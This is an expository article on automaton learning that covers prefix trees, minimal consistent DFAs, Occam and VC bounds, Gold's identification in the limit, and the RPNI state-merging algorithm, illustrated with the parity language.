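# Learning a Rule or Memorising the Examples: Simplicity Bias from Automaton Learning to Neural Networks

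## The task: finding a rule behind labelled strings

Grammatical inference is the problem of recovering a formal rule from some strings that obey it and some that break it. In the best-studied version, the goal is to find a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Researchers have worked on this version since the 1960s. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) mentions practical uses such as learning state machines from large logs, finding invariants of networks and describing the patterns behind software bugs.

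A learner can always reproduce the labels in a finite set of examples by storing them in a list, but the list gives no answer for any other string. A small rule that fits the same examples also labels strings that nobody has labelled. The aim of the task is to get these additional labels, but the rule can get them wrong even when it fits every example.

### Strings, samples and automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. The empty string, written ε, has length 0. A language is any set of strings, and the target language is the one the learner is trying to learn. A labelled sample is a finite set of strings, each marked positive (in the target language) or negative (outside it). In *DFAMiner*, Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024) write the sample as a pair S = (S⁺, S⁻) and give every string outside it a third value, a question mark.

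Negative strings matter because a one-state machine that accepts everything fits any sample of positive strings, so without them a preference for small machines would always pick that machine. In a 1967 paper (abstract reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography), the computer scientist E. Mark Gold distinguished a "text", which presents only strings of the language, from an "informant", which presents all strings and labels each as belonging or not. A labelled sample is a finite piece of what an informant supplies.

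A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states, including one start state and some accepting states. A transition function gives the next state for each state and symbol. The DFA reads a string one symbol at a time, following the transition function, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. Otherwise it rejects the string. A set of strings is a regular language if some DFA accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) intuitively describes regular languages as those a machine can recognise with memory that does not grow with the length of the input.

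A DFA is consistent with a sample if it accepts every string in S⁺ and rejects every string in S⁻. Consistency does not restrict how the DFA classifies the infinitely many other strings.

### Parity and its prefix tree

The parity language contains the strings of 0s and 1s that have an even number of 1s. For example, ε, 0, 11 and 1001 belong to it, while 1, 10 and 111 do not. A machine with two states, Even and Odd, can recognise it. The machine starts in Even, which is the accepting state. A 0 leaves it where it is and a 1 moves it to the other state. On the input 1011, it moves to Odd, stays there, returns to Even and ends in Odd, so it correctly rejects the string, which has three 1s. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) studies a version of this machine that outputs 0 for an even number of 1s and 1 for an odd number, instead of accepting or rejecting.

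Suppose a learner does not know this rule and has only the labels of all seven strings of length at most 2. The strings ε, 0, 00 and 11 are positive, and 1, 01 and 10 are negative. The most literal way to store these labelled strings is a prefix tree, a tree-shaped automaton with one state for each prefix that occurs in the sample.

| State (the prefix read so far) | Label | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
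|---|---|---|---|
| ε (start) | positive | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | positive | 00 | 01 |
| 1 | negative | 10 | 11 |
| 00 | positive | none | none |
| 01 | negative | none | none |
| 10 | negative | none | none |
| 11 | positive | none | none |

The tree classifies all seven strings correctly, but it stores each one separately. Exactly one computation ends in each state, as *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (2016) notes, so the label at one state has no bearing on any other string. Given the input 000, the tree reaches state 00 and has no transition for the final 0. To make the tree classify every string, we can send all missing transitions to an extra rejecting state that the machine never leaves. The machine then accepts only the positive examples, as *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) observes of such trees in general. It would reject 000 and 0011, both of which have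 an even number of 1s.

More data of the same kind does not fix this, because a tree built from all binary strings up to length n still gives no label for strings of length n + 1. The tree also grows quickly. It has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 states, which is 2,047 for length 10 and more than two million for length 20, while the parity machine needs only two states for any length.

### Why the labels do not settle the rule

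The sample alone cannot determine the right generalisation, as a very small case shows. Let the alphabet be {1}, and let the sample have two strings, ε (positive) and 1 (negative). No one-state DFA fits, because a single state either accepts both strings or rejects both. With two states, the start state must accept, and reading a 1 must lead to the other state, which must reject. The only remaining choice is where a second 1 leads.

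If the machine stays in the rejecting state, it accepts only the empty string. If it goes back to the start, it accepts every string of even length. Both machines have two states and fit the sample. They differ on infinitely many strings, namely 11 and every longer string of even length.

For any sample, a string outside it can likewise be labelled either way. If we add the string to the prefix tree as positive or negative, the enlarged tree is still consistent with the original sample, so one consistent DFA accepts the string and another rejects it. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one consistent hypothesis over another. Any learner that classifies new strings has such a bias, whether or not its designer intended it.

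The most studied bias in automaton learning is a preference for few states. A minimum consistent DFA has the fewest states of any DFA that fits the sample. There may be several such DFAs, as in the one-letter example, so preferring fewer states narrows the choice but doesn't always reduce it to one. In that example, an additional label for the string 11 would have broken the tie.

For the seven-string parity sample, the preference for fewer states leaves only one machine. The labels again require two states, one accepting and one rejecting. The string 0 is positive, so reading 0 in the start state must lead back to it. The string 1 is negative, so reading 1 there must lead to the rejecting state. In the rejecting state, reading 0 must leave the machine there because 10 is negative, and reading 1 must return it to the start state because 11 is positive. These four transitions define the parity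 DFA. Without the strings of length 2, the last two transitions would be undetermined, and four two-state machines would fit the remaining labels.

### Which prefixes must stay apart

The argument above depended on which strings could share a state. In general, we can test whether two strings u and v can share a state by adding the same continuation to both. Suppose the language L is known in full. If there is a string w such that exactly one of uw and vw is in L, then w is a distinguishing continuation, and u and v need different states. If they led to the same state, the DFA would give the same answer for uw and vw, so it would get one of them wrong.

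If no continuation distinguishes u from v, one state can serve for both, so we can group such strings into classes. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, a language L is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes. Its smallest DFA then has one state per class and is unique apart from the names of the states. This DFA starts in the class of ε, moves on a symbol a from the class of u to the class of ua, and accepts in the classes whose strings lie in L. Every member of a class gives the same move, because if w distinguished ua from va, then aw would distinguish u from v.

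Parity has two classes. The empty continuation distinguishes a string with an even number of 1s from one with an odd number. No continuation distinguishes two strings of the same parity, since any continuation adds the same number of 1s to both. No DFA recognises the language of strings made of some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s. In this language, 0, 00, 000 and so on all fall into different classes, because the number of 1s that completes one does not complete the others.

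With only a sample, the test can miss differences between prefixes, because a continuation distinguishes two prefixes only if both resulting strings have labels and the labels conflict. Laumen and colleagues call two such prefixes "apart". In their worked example, the target rule is that a and b each occur an even number of times. The sample labels ε, abab and abba as positive, and a, b, ab, aaa, aab, aba, abaa and ababa as negative. The prefixes a and ab are both negative, but adding ab to each gives aab (negative) and abab (positive), so they are apart. Similar conflicts separate all of ε, a, ab and aba from one another. Any machine that fits these eleven labels therefore needs at least four states, which is the number the target rule requires.

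No longer string in the sample begins with b, so the only evidence about the prefix b is its own negative label. That label separates b from ε, but b can still share a state with a, ab or aba, although those three are apart from one another. In the full language b belongs with aba, since both have an even number of a's and an odd number of b's. A learner with only the sample must guess, because at least three four-state machines fit. Ties arise in general because "not apart" in a sample, unlike "not distinguishable" in a known language, does not sort strings into separate classes. A prefix such as b can share a state with either of two others that cannot share one with each other.

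Two prefixes may be unable to share a state even when their labels don't conflict. For example, suppose the alphabet is {1}, the string 11 is positive, and 1111 is negative. No continuation gives ε and 1 conflicting labels, because no two labelled strings differ in length by one. But if ε and 1 led to the same state, the machine would never leave that state and would give 11 and 1111 the same answer.

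### Minimising and merging

Minimising and merging both make an automaton smaller, but only merging is learning. Minimising takes a DFA that already accepts or rejects every string and combines the states that no continuation distinguishes, which changes no answers. Merging takes a prefix tree and combines two states where the labels allow it, even though the sample may not show whether they belong together. This keeps the answers on the sample and creates new ones for other strings.

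For example, the parity tree has eight states once its extra rejecting state is added. Minimising it leaves five states, but the smaller machine still accepts only ε, 0, 00 and 11. If we instead merge the tree's four positive states into one and its three negative states into another, we get the two-state parity machine, which classifies strings of any length correctly. Merrill and Tsilivis make the general point that minimisation alone cannot turn a prefix tree into a DFA that generalises beyond the training set.

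Compression alone can therefore look more impressive than it is. Dell'Erba and colleagues took one benchmark from solving parity games (a kind of infinite game on graphs, unrelated to the parity language). Its prefix tree for strings of length 10 over five letters has 3,369,694 states, while the smallest three-valued automaton that reproduces the sample, question marks included, has 747. That automaton is about 4,500 times smaller, but it still leaves every string outside the sample unlabelled. It is useful as a better starting point for the search that does generalise.

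### Two standards of success

A hypothesis can be judged by a statistical standard or an exact one. The statistical standard assumes that training strings come from some probability distribution, and measures the chance that the hypothesis mislabels a new string drawn from the same distribution. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, uses this standard, and the Occam bound for small hypotheses is a guarantee of this kind. The exact standard, which is older, requires the hypothesis to agree with the target on every string of every length. Shafer's Berkeley lecture notes, *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021), describe Gold's version of the exact standard as a popular formal model of learning until Valiant's arrived.

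A hypothesis that meets the exact standard has zero error under any distribution, but a hypothesis with very low error under one distribution can be far from exact. For example, suppose a DFA computes parity correctly except on strings that begin with twenty 1s, where it gives the opposite answer. On random binary strings of length 50, it errs about once in a million draws, so almost any test would miss the flaw. Yet it is wrong on infinitely many strings, and someone choosing inputs deliberately could make it fail every time.

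A table can do well by the statistical standard if the distribution is narrow enough, so low error is evidence of a rule only where a table would have failed. When all strings have length at most 10, the full prefix tree covers every possible draw and never errs. With random strings of length 50, a table is almost no help, because a million examples cover less than a billionth of the possibilities.

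For DFAs, the exact standard can be met with finite data. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) adapts Gold's setting by giving the learner all strings up to some length N with their labels. Gold's learner goes through the hypotheses in a fixed order and returns the first that fits. If the order runs from simple to complex, the learner will eventually settle on the target, but Gold's result does not indicate how large N must be. Chen and colleagues show that N = 2c − 2 is enough for a target DFA with c states.

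That number follows from the size of the machines. The target itself fits the data, so the learner returns a machine with at most c states. If two machines of that size differ on any string, they differ on one of length at most 2c − 2. The learner's machine and the target agree on every string up to that length, because the data include them all, so they agree everywhere. For parity, c is 2 and the length is 2, which matches the seven-string sample above. The one-letter tie arose because its sample was one string short.

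For ten states, the guarantee requires labels for all 524,287 binary strings of up to 18 symbols. The learner also needs to be given an upper limit on c, because no finite sample can rule out a larger machine that departs from the rule on longer strings. The guarantee also depends on the learner returning the smallest consistent hypothesis. van Rossem and Saxe trained recurrent neural networks, which update an internal vector symbol by symbol, on short parity sequences and found correct behaviour on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. The training objective did not penalise errors on sequences longer than those used in training. Correct behaviour at length 10,000 is strong evidence that a network has not just memorised a table, but showing that it meets the exact standard requires an argument about its internal states.

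## Why a small hypothesis that fits should predict well

A two-state machine can fit a sample by luck and still be wrong about most other strings. But there are only a few dozen two-state machines, so there are few that could fit by luck, and each further random example makes a lucky fit less likely. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) built a theorem of PAC learning on this idea in *Occam's razor*, named after the maxim of preferring the simpler explanation.

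### The Occam bound

Suppose we fix a finite class H of hypotheses before looking at any data, and the training strings are drawn independently from one probability distribution and labelled correctly. A hypothesis's error is, as before, the probability that it mislabels a new string from that distribution.

Consider a single hypothesis with error above ε. It labels one random string correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent strings with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad hypotheses in the class. The chance that at least one of them fits the whole sample is no more than the sum of their separate chances, or |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

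ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H that fits all m examples has error at most ε. The guarantee therefore covers whichever of these hypotheses the learner picks after seeing the data. It depends on the size of H only through its logarithm, so the learner can use a very large class.

The probability 1 − δ refers to the draw of the sample. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, stresses that such a guarantee describes a method's reliability before the data are seen. With δ = 0.05, some bad hypothesis in H fits the data in at most one sample in twenty. It does not strictly follow that the particular machine learned from a given sample is good with probability 95%.

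### Counting automata

To apply the bound to DFAs, we need to count them. We consider DFAs with n states over the alphabet {0, 1}, with the first state as the start state. Each of the 2n pairs of a state and a symbol can lead to any of n states, which gives n²ⁿ transition functions. Each state either accepts or rejects, which gives 2ⁿ choices of accepting states. The class therefore has at most n²ⁿ·2ⁿ members, so ln|H| is at most 2n ln n + n ln 2.

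For two states there are 16 × 4 = 64 machines, and ln 64 is about 4.16. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. The two logarithms add up to about 7.15 before rounding, so an error bound of 0.1 requires m to be at least 7.15/0.1 = 71.5, or 72 strings.

| States | Machines, at most | ln of that number | Random strings needed for error 0.1 and δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 4.2 | 72 |
| 5 | 312,500,000 | 19.6 | 226 |
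| 10 | about 10²³ | 53.0 | 560 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁸⁵ | 425.9 | 4,289 |

These figures are higher than necessary because many machines recognise the same language. Of the 64 two-state machines, 40 accept every string or none, either because both states have the same label or because the machine never reaches its second state. The other 24 each recognise a different language, which makes 26 languages in total. Using 26 instead of 64 in the bound lowers the requirement from 72 strings to 63.

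The calculation does not depend on the length of the strings. For a ten-state target, 560 random strings are enough whether they have 20 symbols or 2,000. The exact standard required all 524,287 binary strings of up to 18 symbols for a target of that size. The much smaller sample gives a weaker guarantee of at least 90% accuracy on strings from the same distribution, and no guarantee for strings from other distributions.

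So far we have assumed that someone fixed n in advance. A learner that looks for the smallest consistent DFA finds out n only from the data. We can allow for this by dividing δ among the sizes, with δ/2 for one-state machines, δ/4 for two-state machines and δ/2ⁿ in general. The shares add up to no more than δ, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. An n-state machine that fits then has error at most

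(ln|Hₙ| + n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where Hₙ is the class of n-state machines. Not knowing the size raises the requirement from 72 strings to 86 for two states, and from 560 to 630 for ten.

In a sequel, Sterkenburg (2026) gives the general form of this device. Each class in a sequence receives a weight, the weights sum to at most 1, and a class with a lower weight gets a looser bound. With the weights above, the smallest consistent DFA has the best guarantee of any consistent DFA. But we chose those weights, and other weights, also fixed in advance, would favour other machines.

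### Why the prefix tree gets no guarantee

A prefix tree also fits its sample perfectly. To apply the bound to it, we need a class, fixed beforehand, that contains whatever tree the learner builds. A set of m different strings has 2ᵐ possible labellings, and each produces a different tree, so ln|H| is at least m ln 2. However large m becomes, the error bound is therefore at least ln 2, or about 0.69, which is higher than the 0.5 error of guessing by coin toss.

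On parity, the tree does almost exactly as badly as guessing. Half of all 50-symbol strings have an even number of 1s, and if the tree rejects every string it has not stored, it wrongly rejects nearly all such strings when they are drawn at random.

No proof could give a sample size that guarantees prefix trees will predict well for every distribution. A class of hypotheses shatters a set of strings if its hypotheses produce every possible labelling of the set. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Sterkenburg sets out their central theorem, which states that some learner can get close to the best hypothesis in a class, from a sample size that works for every distribution, exactly when the class has finite VC dimension. Two-state machines recognise 26 languages, which is too few to produce all 32 labellings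 of five strings, so their VC dimension is at most 4. Prefix trees produce every labelling of every finite set, so their VC dimension is infinite, as is that of the class of all DFAs.

A hypothesis can grow with the sample and still predict well, as long as it grows more slowly. There are fewer than 2^(b+1) descriptions of b bits or fewer, so a consistent hypothesis that takes b bits to write down has an error bound of roughly 0.7·b/m, plus a term that shrinks as m grows. The bound falls towards zero if b grows like the square root of m, but not if b grows in proportion to m, as it does for a table.

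An Occam algorithm is a polynomial-time method that always returns a consistent hypothesis of nearly minimum size. Blumer and colleagues proved that any such algorithm is a PAC learner. The obstacle for DFAs is computing time, because finding the smallest consistent one is NP-hard.

### Learning the rule exactly

Gold's learner, which goes through a list of hypotheses and keeps the first that fits, is meant to meet the exact standard. Suppose labelled strings arrive one by one and every string eventually appears. If the target is number k on the list, at most k − 1 wrong hypotheses come before it, and each disagrees with the target on at least one string. Once those strings have arrived, the first hypothesis that fits is correct, and no later example can contradict it. Gold called this identification in the limit.

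The proof does not use simplicity. We could order the list at random, and the learner would still succeed as long as every DFA appeared at some finite position. The order affects only how much data the learner needs before it settles. Gold's theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer small machines unless we also care about the amount of data.

The learner needs the negative strings. In the same 1967 paper, Gold proved that no learner can identify every regular language from positive strings alone. An example using only strings of ones shows why. Let Fₖ be the language of all strings of at most k ones, and let A be the language of all strings of ones. These languages are all regular.

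Suppose a learner succeeds on every Fₖ. A teacher repeats the strings ε and 1 until the learner guesses F₁, which it must eventually do because it succeeds on F₁. The teacher then adds 11 and repeats the three strings until the learner guesses F₂, then adds 111, and so on. Continued forever, this process shows every string of ones and nothing else, so it is a valid presentation of A. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on A.

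The same family is easy to learn with negative strings. The learner guesses A until it sees one, and from then on it guesses the Fₖ whose longest string is the longest positive string so far.

Memorising works when every target language is finite, because a learner that always guesses exactly the set of strings it has seen will identify any finite language from positive strings alone. Gold's theorem shows that a learner that succeeds on all finite languages must fail on some infinite ones.

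### How long the training strings have to be

Chen and colleagues study the version of Gold's learner that lists hypotheses from simplest to most complex, and call it the minimum-complexity interpolator. For DFAs, complexity is the number of states. As we saw, all strings up to length 2n − 2 are enough to learn an n-state target. The proof shows where this number comes from and how to construct the DFA from the labels.

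Suppose the smallest DFA for the target has n states, with n at least 2. Two states are in the same group at level i if they accept exactly the same continuations of at most i symbols. At level 0 there are two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. Moving up a level can only split groups.

Suppose that moving from level i to level i + 1 splits no group. Two states in the same group then agree on all continuations of up to i + 1 symbols, so after reading any one symbol, they lead to states that agree on continuations of up to i symbols. Since no group split, those states also agree on continuations of up to i + 1 symbols, so the original two agree up to i + 2. Repeating the argument shows that they agree on every continuation, which the Myhill–Nerode theorem rules out for two different states of a smallest DFA. So every level must split at least one group until each state has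 its own. There are two groups at the start, so this takes at most n − 2 more levels.

Each state can be reached with a string of at most n − 1 symbols, because a shortest path never visits a state twice. Following a transition from that state takes one more symbol, for a total of at most n. Continuations of up to n − 2 symbols then identify the state that the transition reaches, so the longest string needed has n + (n − 2) = 2n − 2 symbols.

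Given these labels, we can sort the prefixes into groups by their answers. Each group is a state, and the labels also determine the transitions. This works for any target with at most n states, so two different languages of that size must differ on some string of length at most 2n − 2. The interpolator's guarantee depends on this.

For parity, n − 2 is 0, so the empty continuation is enough to tell the two states apart. The labels of 0, 1, 10 and 11 give the four transitions, as they did in the seven-string sample.

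Chen and colleagues also prove that no other learner does better in the worst case. Suppose two different targets of complexity at most c agree on all strings up to length N. A learner that sees only those strings receives the same data for both targets, so it returns the same answer and is wrong about at least one. The interpolator only needs strings long enough to distinguish any two different targets of complexity at most c, and every other learner needs strings at least that long. This result is a better argument than Gold's theorem for trying simple hypotheses first, because it concerns how much data the learner needs. But it holds for every complexity measure, however odd, so we cannot use it to choose between measures.

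The result for DFAs does not extend to context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules that can describe languages no DFA can recognise. For example, the rules "replace S by 0S1" and "replace S by nothing" generate the strings of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Gold's learner still identifies every context-free language in the limit, so for each grammar size some length of training string is enough. But Chen and colleagues show that no computable function of the grammar's size bounds this length.

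If such a function existed, we could use it to decide whether two grammars generate the same language. We would compute the bound for the larger grammar and check whether the two agree on all strings up to that length. But no algorithm can decide equivalence for all pairs of grammars, even when each rule has at most one replaceable symbol on its right-hand side. More generally, a computable bound exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether two hypotheses are equivalent. Such an algorithm exists for DFAs, which is one reason they are a good setting for studying exact learning.

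### Any small class will do

The Occam bound does not prove that simple rules are more likely to be true. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a response to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, remarks that key passages in the original papers could easily give the impression that it does. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) objects to the common idea that such results explain or even prove Occam's razor.

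The derivation used only the number of hypotheses in H. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we pick 64 machines at random from those with a thousand states. If one of them fits 72 random strings, it has the same guarantee as a two-state machine that fits them. Such a fit is very unlikely, because a machine unrelated to the target would have to match all 72 labels by chance. The fit would be impressive because we chose a short list of machines beforehand, whether or not those machines are simple.

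Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, nine years before the theorem of Blumer and colleagues. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, Pearl wrote that the role of simplicity in his own results "was only incidental to the analysis". Herrmann later described an "Anti-Occam algorithm" that selects small classes of complicated hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee. Simplicity is a convenient way to keep a class small, because there are few short descriptions, but a small class can also consist of long ones.

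Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a converse in 1990. For many classes, any efficient PAC learner can be turned into an Occam algorithm, so efficient learning implies that the sample can be compressed. To do this, we run the learner on random draws from the sample. It returns a hypothesis that mislabels only a few of the sample strings, and we attach a list of corrections. The result fits the whole sample and is still much shorter than a table of all the examples.

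The proof requires a class that is closed under exception lists, meaning that adding a few corrections to a hypothesis gives another hypothesis in the class that is not much larger. For DFAs, we can build a prefix tree of the exceptional strings and give them their correct labels. A string that leaves the tree continues in the original machine. This adds at most one state for each prefix of an exception.

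In Board and Pitt's construction, the size of the final hypothesis depended on δ. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed this dependence. Such classes can therefore be learned efficiently if and only if their samples can be compressed efficiently. This equivalence does not settle whether the shorter of two consistent hypotheses is more likely to be right.

### Simple in which encoding?

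The number of states a DFA needs can depend on the direction in which it reads, so it isn't an objective measure of a rule's simplicity. One example is the set of binary strings whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1. A DFA that reads from left to right needs 1,024 states, because the string could end at any point and the state must therefore record the last ten symbols. A DFA that reads from right to left needs only 12 states, because it just has to count to ten and check one symbol.

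The Occam bound changes accordingly. To learn the same target with error 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a learner needs about 710 random strings if it searches the 12-state machines that read from right to left, but about 149,000 if it searches the 1,024-state machines that read from left to right. More generally, Sterkenburg points out that for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, we can design another language in which it is complex.

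The VC dimension avoids this problem because it depends only on which labellings a class can produce, not on how its members are described. It can differ sharply from everyday measures of simplicity. The sine curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but the class has infinite VC dimension because a suitable α can match any labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points. Vapnik concluded in 1998 that Occam's razor, in the sense of preferring fewer parameters, was misleading.

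Sterkenburg argues that the VC dimension is nevertheless a reasonable measure of simplicity, because a class that can fit fewer patterns is simpler in a clear sense. But it applies only to classes of hypotheses, so it cannot rank two individual hypotheses that both fit the data. A class with a single member has VC dimension 0, whether that member is the parity machine or a machine with a million arbitrary states.

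### No free lunch

Suppose we give equal weight to every possible labelling of the 2,047 binary strings of length at most 10. A learner sees the labels of some strings and predicts the rest. For any string it has not seen, exactly half of the labellings that agree with its data make the string positive, so its average error on unseen strings is one half whatever it predicts. This is true whether the learner returns the smallest consistent DFA, a table or the largest machine it can find. Results of this kind, which go back to David Wolpert's work in the 1990s, are called no-free-lunch theorems.

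The computer scientist Pedro Domingos used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue against one version of Occam's razor. As Sterkenburg reports, Domingos accepted the version that recommends simple hypotheses because simplicity is desirable in itself. He rejected the version that claims that, of two hypotheses with the same training error, the simpler is likely to have lower error on new data. He argued that this cannot be true in general, since for every domain where the simpler hypothesis does better there is another where it does worse. To those who appealed to the Occam bound, he replied that it applies if we choose a small class in advance and happen to find a member that fits, but that the theory gives no guidance on which class to choose.

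The no-free-lunch theorems do not contradict the Occam bound. They average over all possible labellings of the strings, which is equivalent to choosing each label by a fair coin toss. With labels chosen this way, the chance that any two-state machine fits 72 different strings is less than one in 10²⁰. In nearly all labellings the learner finds no small machine that fits, so the bound gives no guarantee.

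The bound treats the target as fixed before the sample is drawn, so it also covers targets that follow parity on one particular sample and do the opposite everywhere else. Given that sample, the smallest consistent DFA is wrong on every new string. But a random sample is very unlikely to fall entirely on those few strings unless the distribution favours them so heavily that errors on the others hardly matter.

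Sterkenburg accepts what Domingos says about the theorems and defends a more limited claim. No argument can show that a particular class is right for every problem. But we can guarantee finding nearly the best hypothesis in our class only if the class has finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. This is a reason to express what we already know about a problem as a small class. Prior knowledge also has to limit how small the class becomes, because smallness alone would favour a class with one member, which leaves nothing to learn.

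In the 2026 sequel, Sterkenburg concedes that this limit may often be too tight for the advice to be useful, because people frequently know too little to justify a small class. He addresses this with the weighted sequence of classes, which lets the data help decide how large a class to use. He also emphasises that with a small class and enough data, a poor choice of class will probably show up as a poor fit to the training set. A table can't reveal a poor choice this way because it always fits its training set.

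Weighting all labellings equally is also an assumption, and a strange one for many problems. DFAs with at most ten states produce fewer than one in 2¹⁹⁷⁰ of the labellings of strings up to length 10. We still have good reason to expect one of these rare labellings when inferring a communication protocol from a program's logs, because a programmer wrote the rule and the program runs with limited memory. That reason is missing if the data is a list of valid licence keys that a company generated at random. The table is then the right hypothesis, and a small DFA that happened to fit a sample of the keys would accept keys the company never issued.

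## Generalising by merging states

Gold's learner tries machines in order of size, which is infeasible because there are up to 10²³ machines with ten states. State merging instead starts from the prefix tree and shrinks it one merge at a time, keeping a merge only if the machine still labels every example in the sample correctly.

Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin proved in a 1973 book that a simple merging algorithm finds the smallest consistent DFA when the sample contains all strings up to a given length (cited in Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998, *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*). Real samples are rarely this complete. In 1992 José Oncina and Pedro García published RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference), which can find the target DFA from far fewer strings if they are the right ones.

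### The RPNI algorithm

RPNI uses three colours to track its progress. Red states will be in the final machine. Blue states are one transition away from a red state, and the algorithm has yet to decide what to do with them. All other states are white.

1. Build the prefix tree, with each state positive, negative or unlabelled. Colour the start state red, its children blue and the rest white.
2. Take the first blue state in shortlex order, which puts shorter prefixes first and sorts prefixes of equal length alphabetically.
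3. Try to merge it with each red state, in the same order. To do this, redirect the transition that enters the blue state so that it enters the red one, then fold the blue state's subtree into the machine.
4. If folding brings a positive and a negative label together in one state, undo the whole merge and try the next red state. Otherwise keep the merge.
5. If every red state has failed, promote the blue state by colouring it red.
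6. Colour blue every white state that a red state now leads to, and go back to step 2. Stop when no blue states remain.

Folding is necessary because a DFA can have only one next state for each symbol. If a red state and a blue state both have a transition on 0, merging them would create a state with two transitions on 0. The targets of those transitions must therefore merge too, then the targets' targets, and so on down the subtree. If the blue state has a branch that the red state lacks, the red state gains it.

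One merge can therefore force many others, and any of them can reveal a conflict. In the earlier example, with 11 positive and 1111 negative, such a conflict prevents RPNI from merging ε and 1.

The procedure runs in time polynomial in the size of the sample. Each attempt walks through the blue state's subtree at most once, and the number of attempts is at most the number of tree states times the number of red states.

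### Parity, merge by merge

The tree for all binary strings of length at most 2 has seven states. RPNI makes five attempts on it.

| Attempt | Blue state | Red state | Result of merging and folding | Outcome | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ε | 00 joins ε and 01 joins 1; all labels agree | kept | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | ε | a negative label meets a positive one | undone; 1 becomes red | 4 |
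| 3 | 10 | ε | a negative label meets a positive one | undone | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | both are negative | kept | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | ε | both are positive | kept | 2 |

The first merge removes three states. It makes the start state lead back to itself on 0, so 00 has to end there too, and 01 has to end wherever 1 ends. After the last merge, two states remain, Even and Odd, with the four transitions of the parity DFA.

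Published versions of RPNI differ in details that can change the result. *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025) builds the tree from only the positive strings and uses the negative strings to check each merge. On this sample, that version would leave Odd without a transition on 0, because no positive string begins with 10. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) remarks that RPNI does not fully specify the order of merges, but the pseudocode in the one-counter paper does.

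### When a string is missing

RPNI still returns the parity machine if we delete any one of ε, 0, 1, 00 and 01 from the sample. For example, if the label of 1 is missing, the first merge folds the state for 01 into the state for 1, which gives it a negative label.

The strings 10 and 11 are different. Without 10, the tree has no state for that prefix, and RPNI returns a two-state machine in which Odd has no transition on 0. If we treat missing transitions as rejections, the machine rejects 10, which happens to be correct, but it also wrongly rejects 101.

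A worse error occurs if we replace the seventh string, 10, with 10111, which is positive because it has four 1s. The first two attempts go as before. RPNI then tries to merge 10, which now has no label, with ε. Folding merges 101 with 1 and 1011 with 11, but neither 101 nor 1011 has a label that could conflict. The last state, 10111, has no counterpart, so it becomes a new branch from state 11. Since no labels conflict, RPNI keeps the merge, although 10 and ε have different parity.

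This mistake blocks a correct merge. The state 11 belongs with ε, but in its new branch a further 1 leads to a positive state, while a 1 from ε leads to a negative one. RPNI undoes the merge, also fails to merge 11 with 1, and so promotes 11. The final automaton has three states and accepts 10 and 111, which both have an odd number of 1s.

The two-state parity machine also fits these seven strings, and no other two-state machine does. The sample therefore determines the smallest consistent DFA, but RPNI does not find it. RPNI cannot always find the smallest consistent DFA unless P = NP, because it runs in polynomial time and the problem is NP-hard, as *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) points out. In practice, its output is often small.

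### Characteristic samples

Given a characteristic sample for a target language, RPNI returns the target, even if we add more correctly labelled strings. To construct such a sample, we start from the smallest DFA for the target and assume it has n ≥ 2 states. Each state's access string is the first string in shortlex order that reaches it. For parity, the access strings are ε and 1. Extending each access string by one symbol gives the prefixes that RPNI will consider as blue states, which for parity are 0, 1, 10 and 11.

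The sample must include every access string with its label. If an access string u and another access string or extension v reach different states, the sample must also contain uw and vw, with opposite labels, for some continuation w. For parity the empty continuation always works, so the five strings ε, 0, 1, 10 and 11 are enough.

To see why such a sample guarantees success, suppose every merge so far has been correct, meaning that the merged prefixes reach the same state of the target. RPNI then compares a blue state v with a red state u. If u and v reach different target states, the sample contains uw and vw with opposite labels for some suffix w. Merging u and v makes both strings end in the same state, so RPNI finds the conflict and undoes the merge. If u and v reach the same target state, no conflict can arise, because all the labels come from the target.

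A blue state that cannot merge with any red state must therefore correspond to a new state of the target. RPNI takes blue states in shortlex order, so the string that leads to this blue state is the new state's access string, and the sample also covers the next comparisons. Additional correct labels do no harm because they cannot cause a false conflict.

A ten-state target over two symbols has 10 access strings and at most 11 other extensions, which form at most 144 pairs that need separating. Each pair takes two strings, and the access strings need labels too, so the sample has at most 298 of the 524,287 strings of up to 18 symbols. The number of strings in the sample grows roughly with the square of the number of states. *Passive Learning of Regular Data Languages in Polynomial Time and Data* summarises the result by saying that RPNI identifies regular languages in polynomial time and data.

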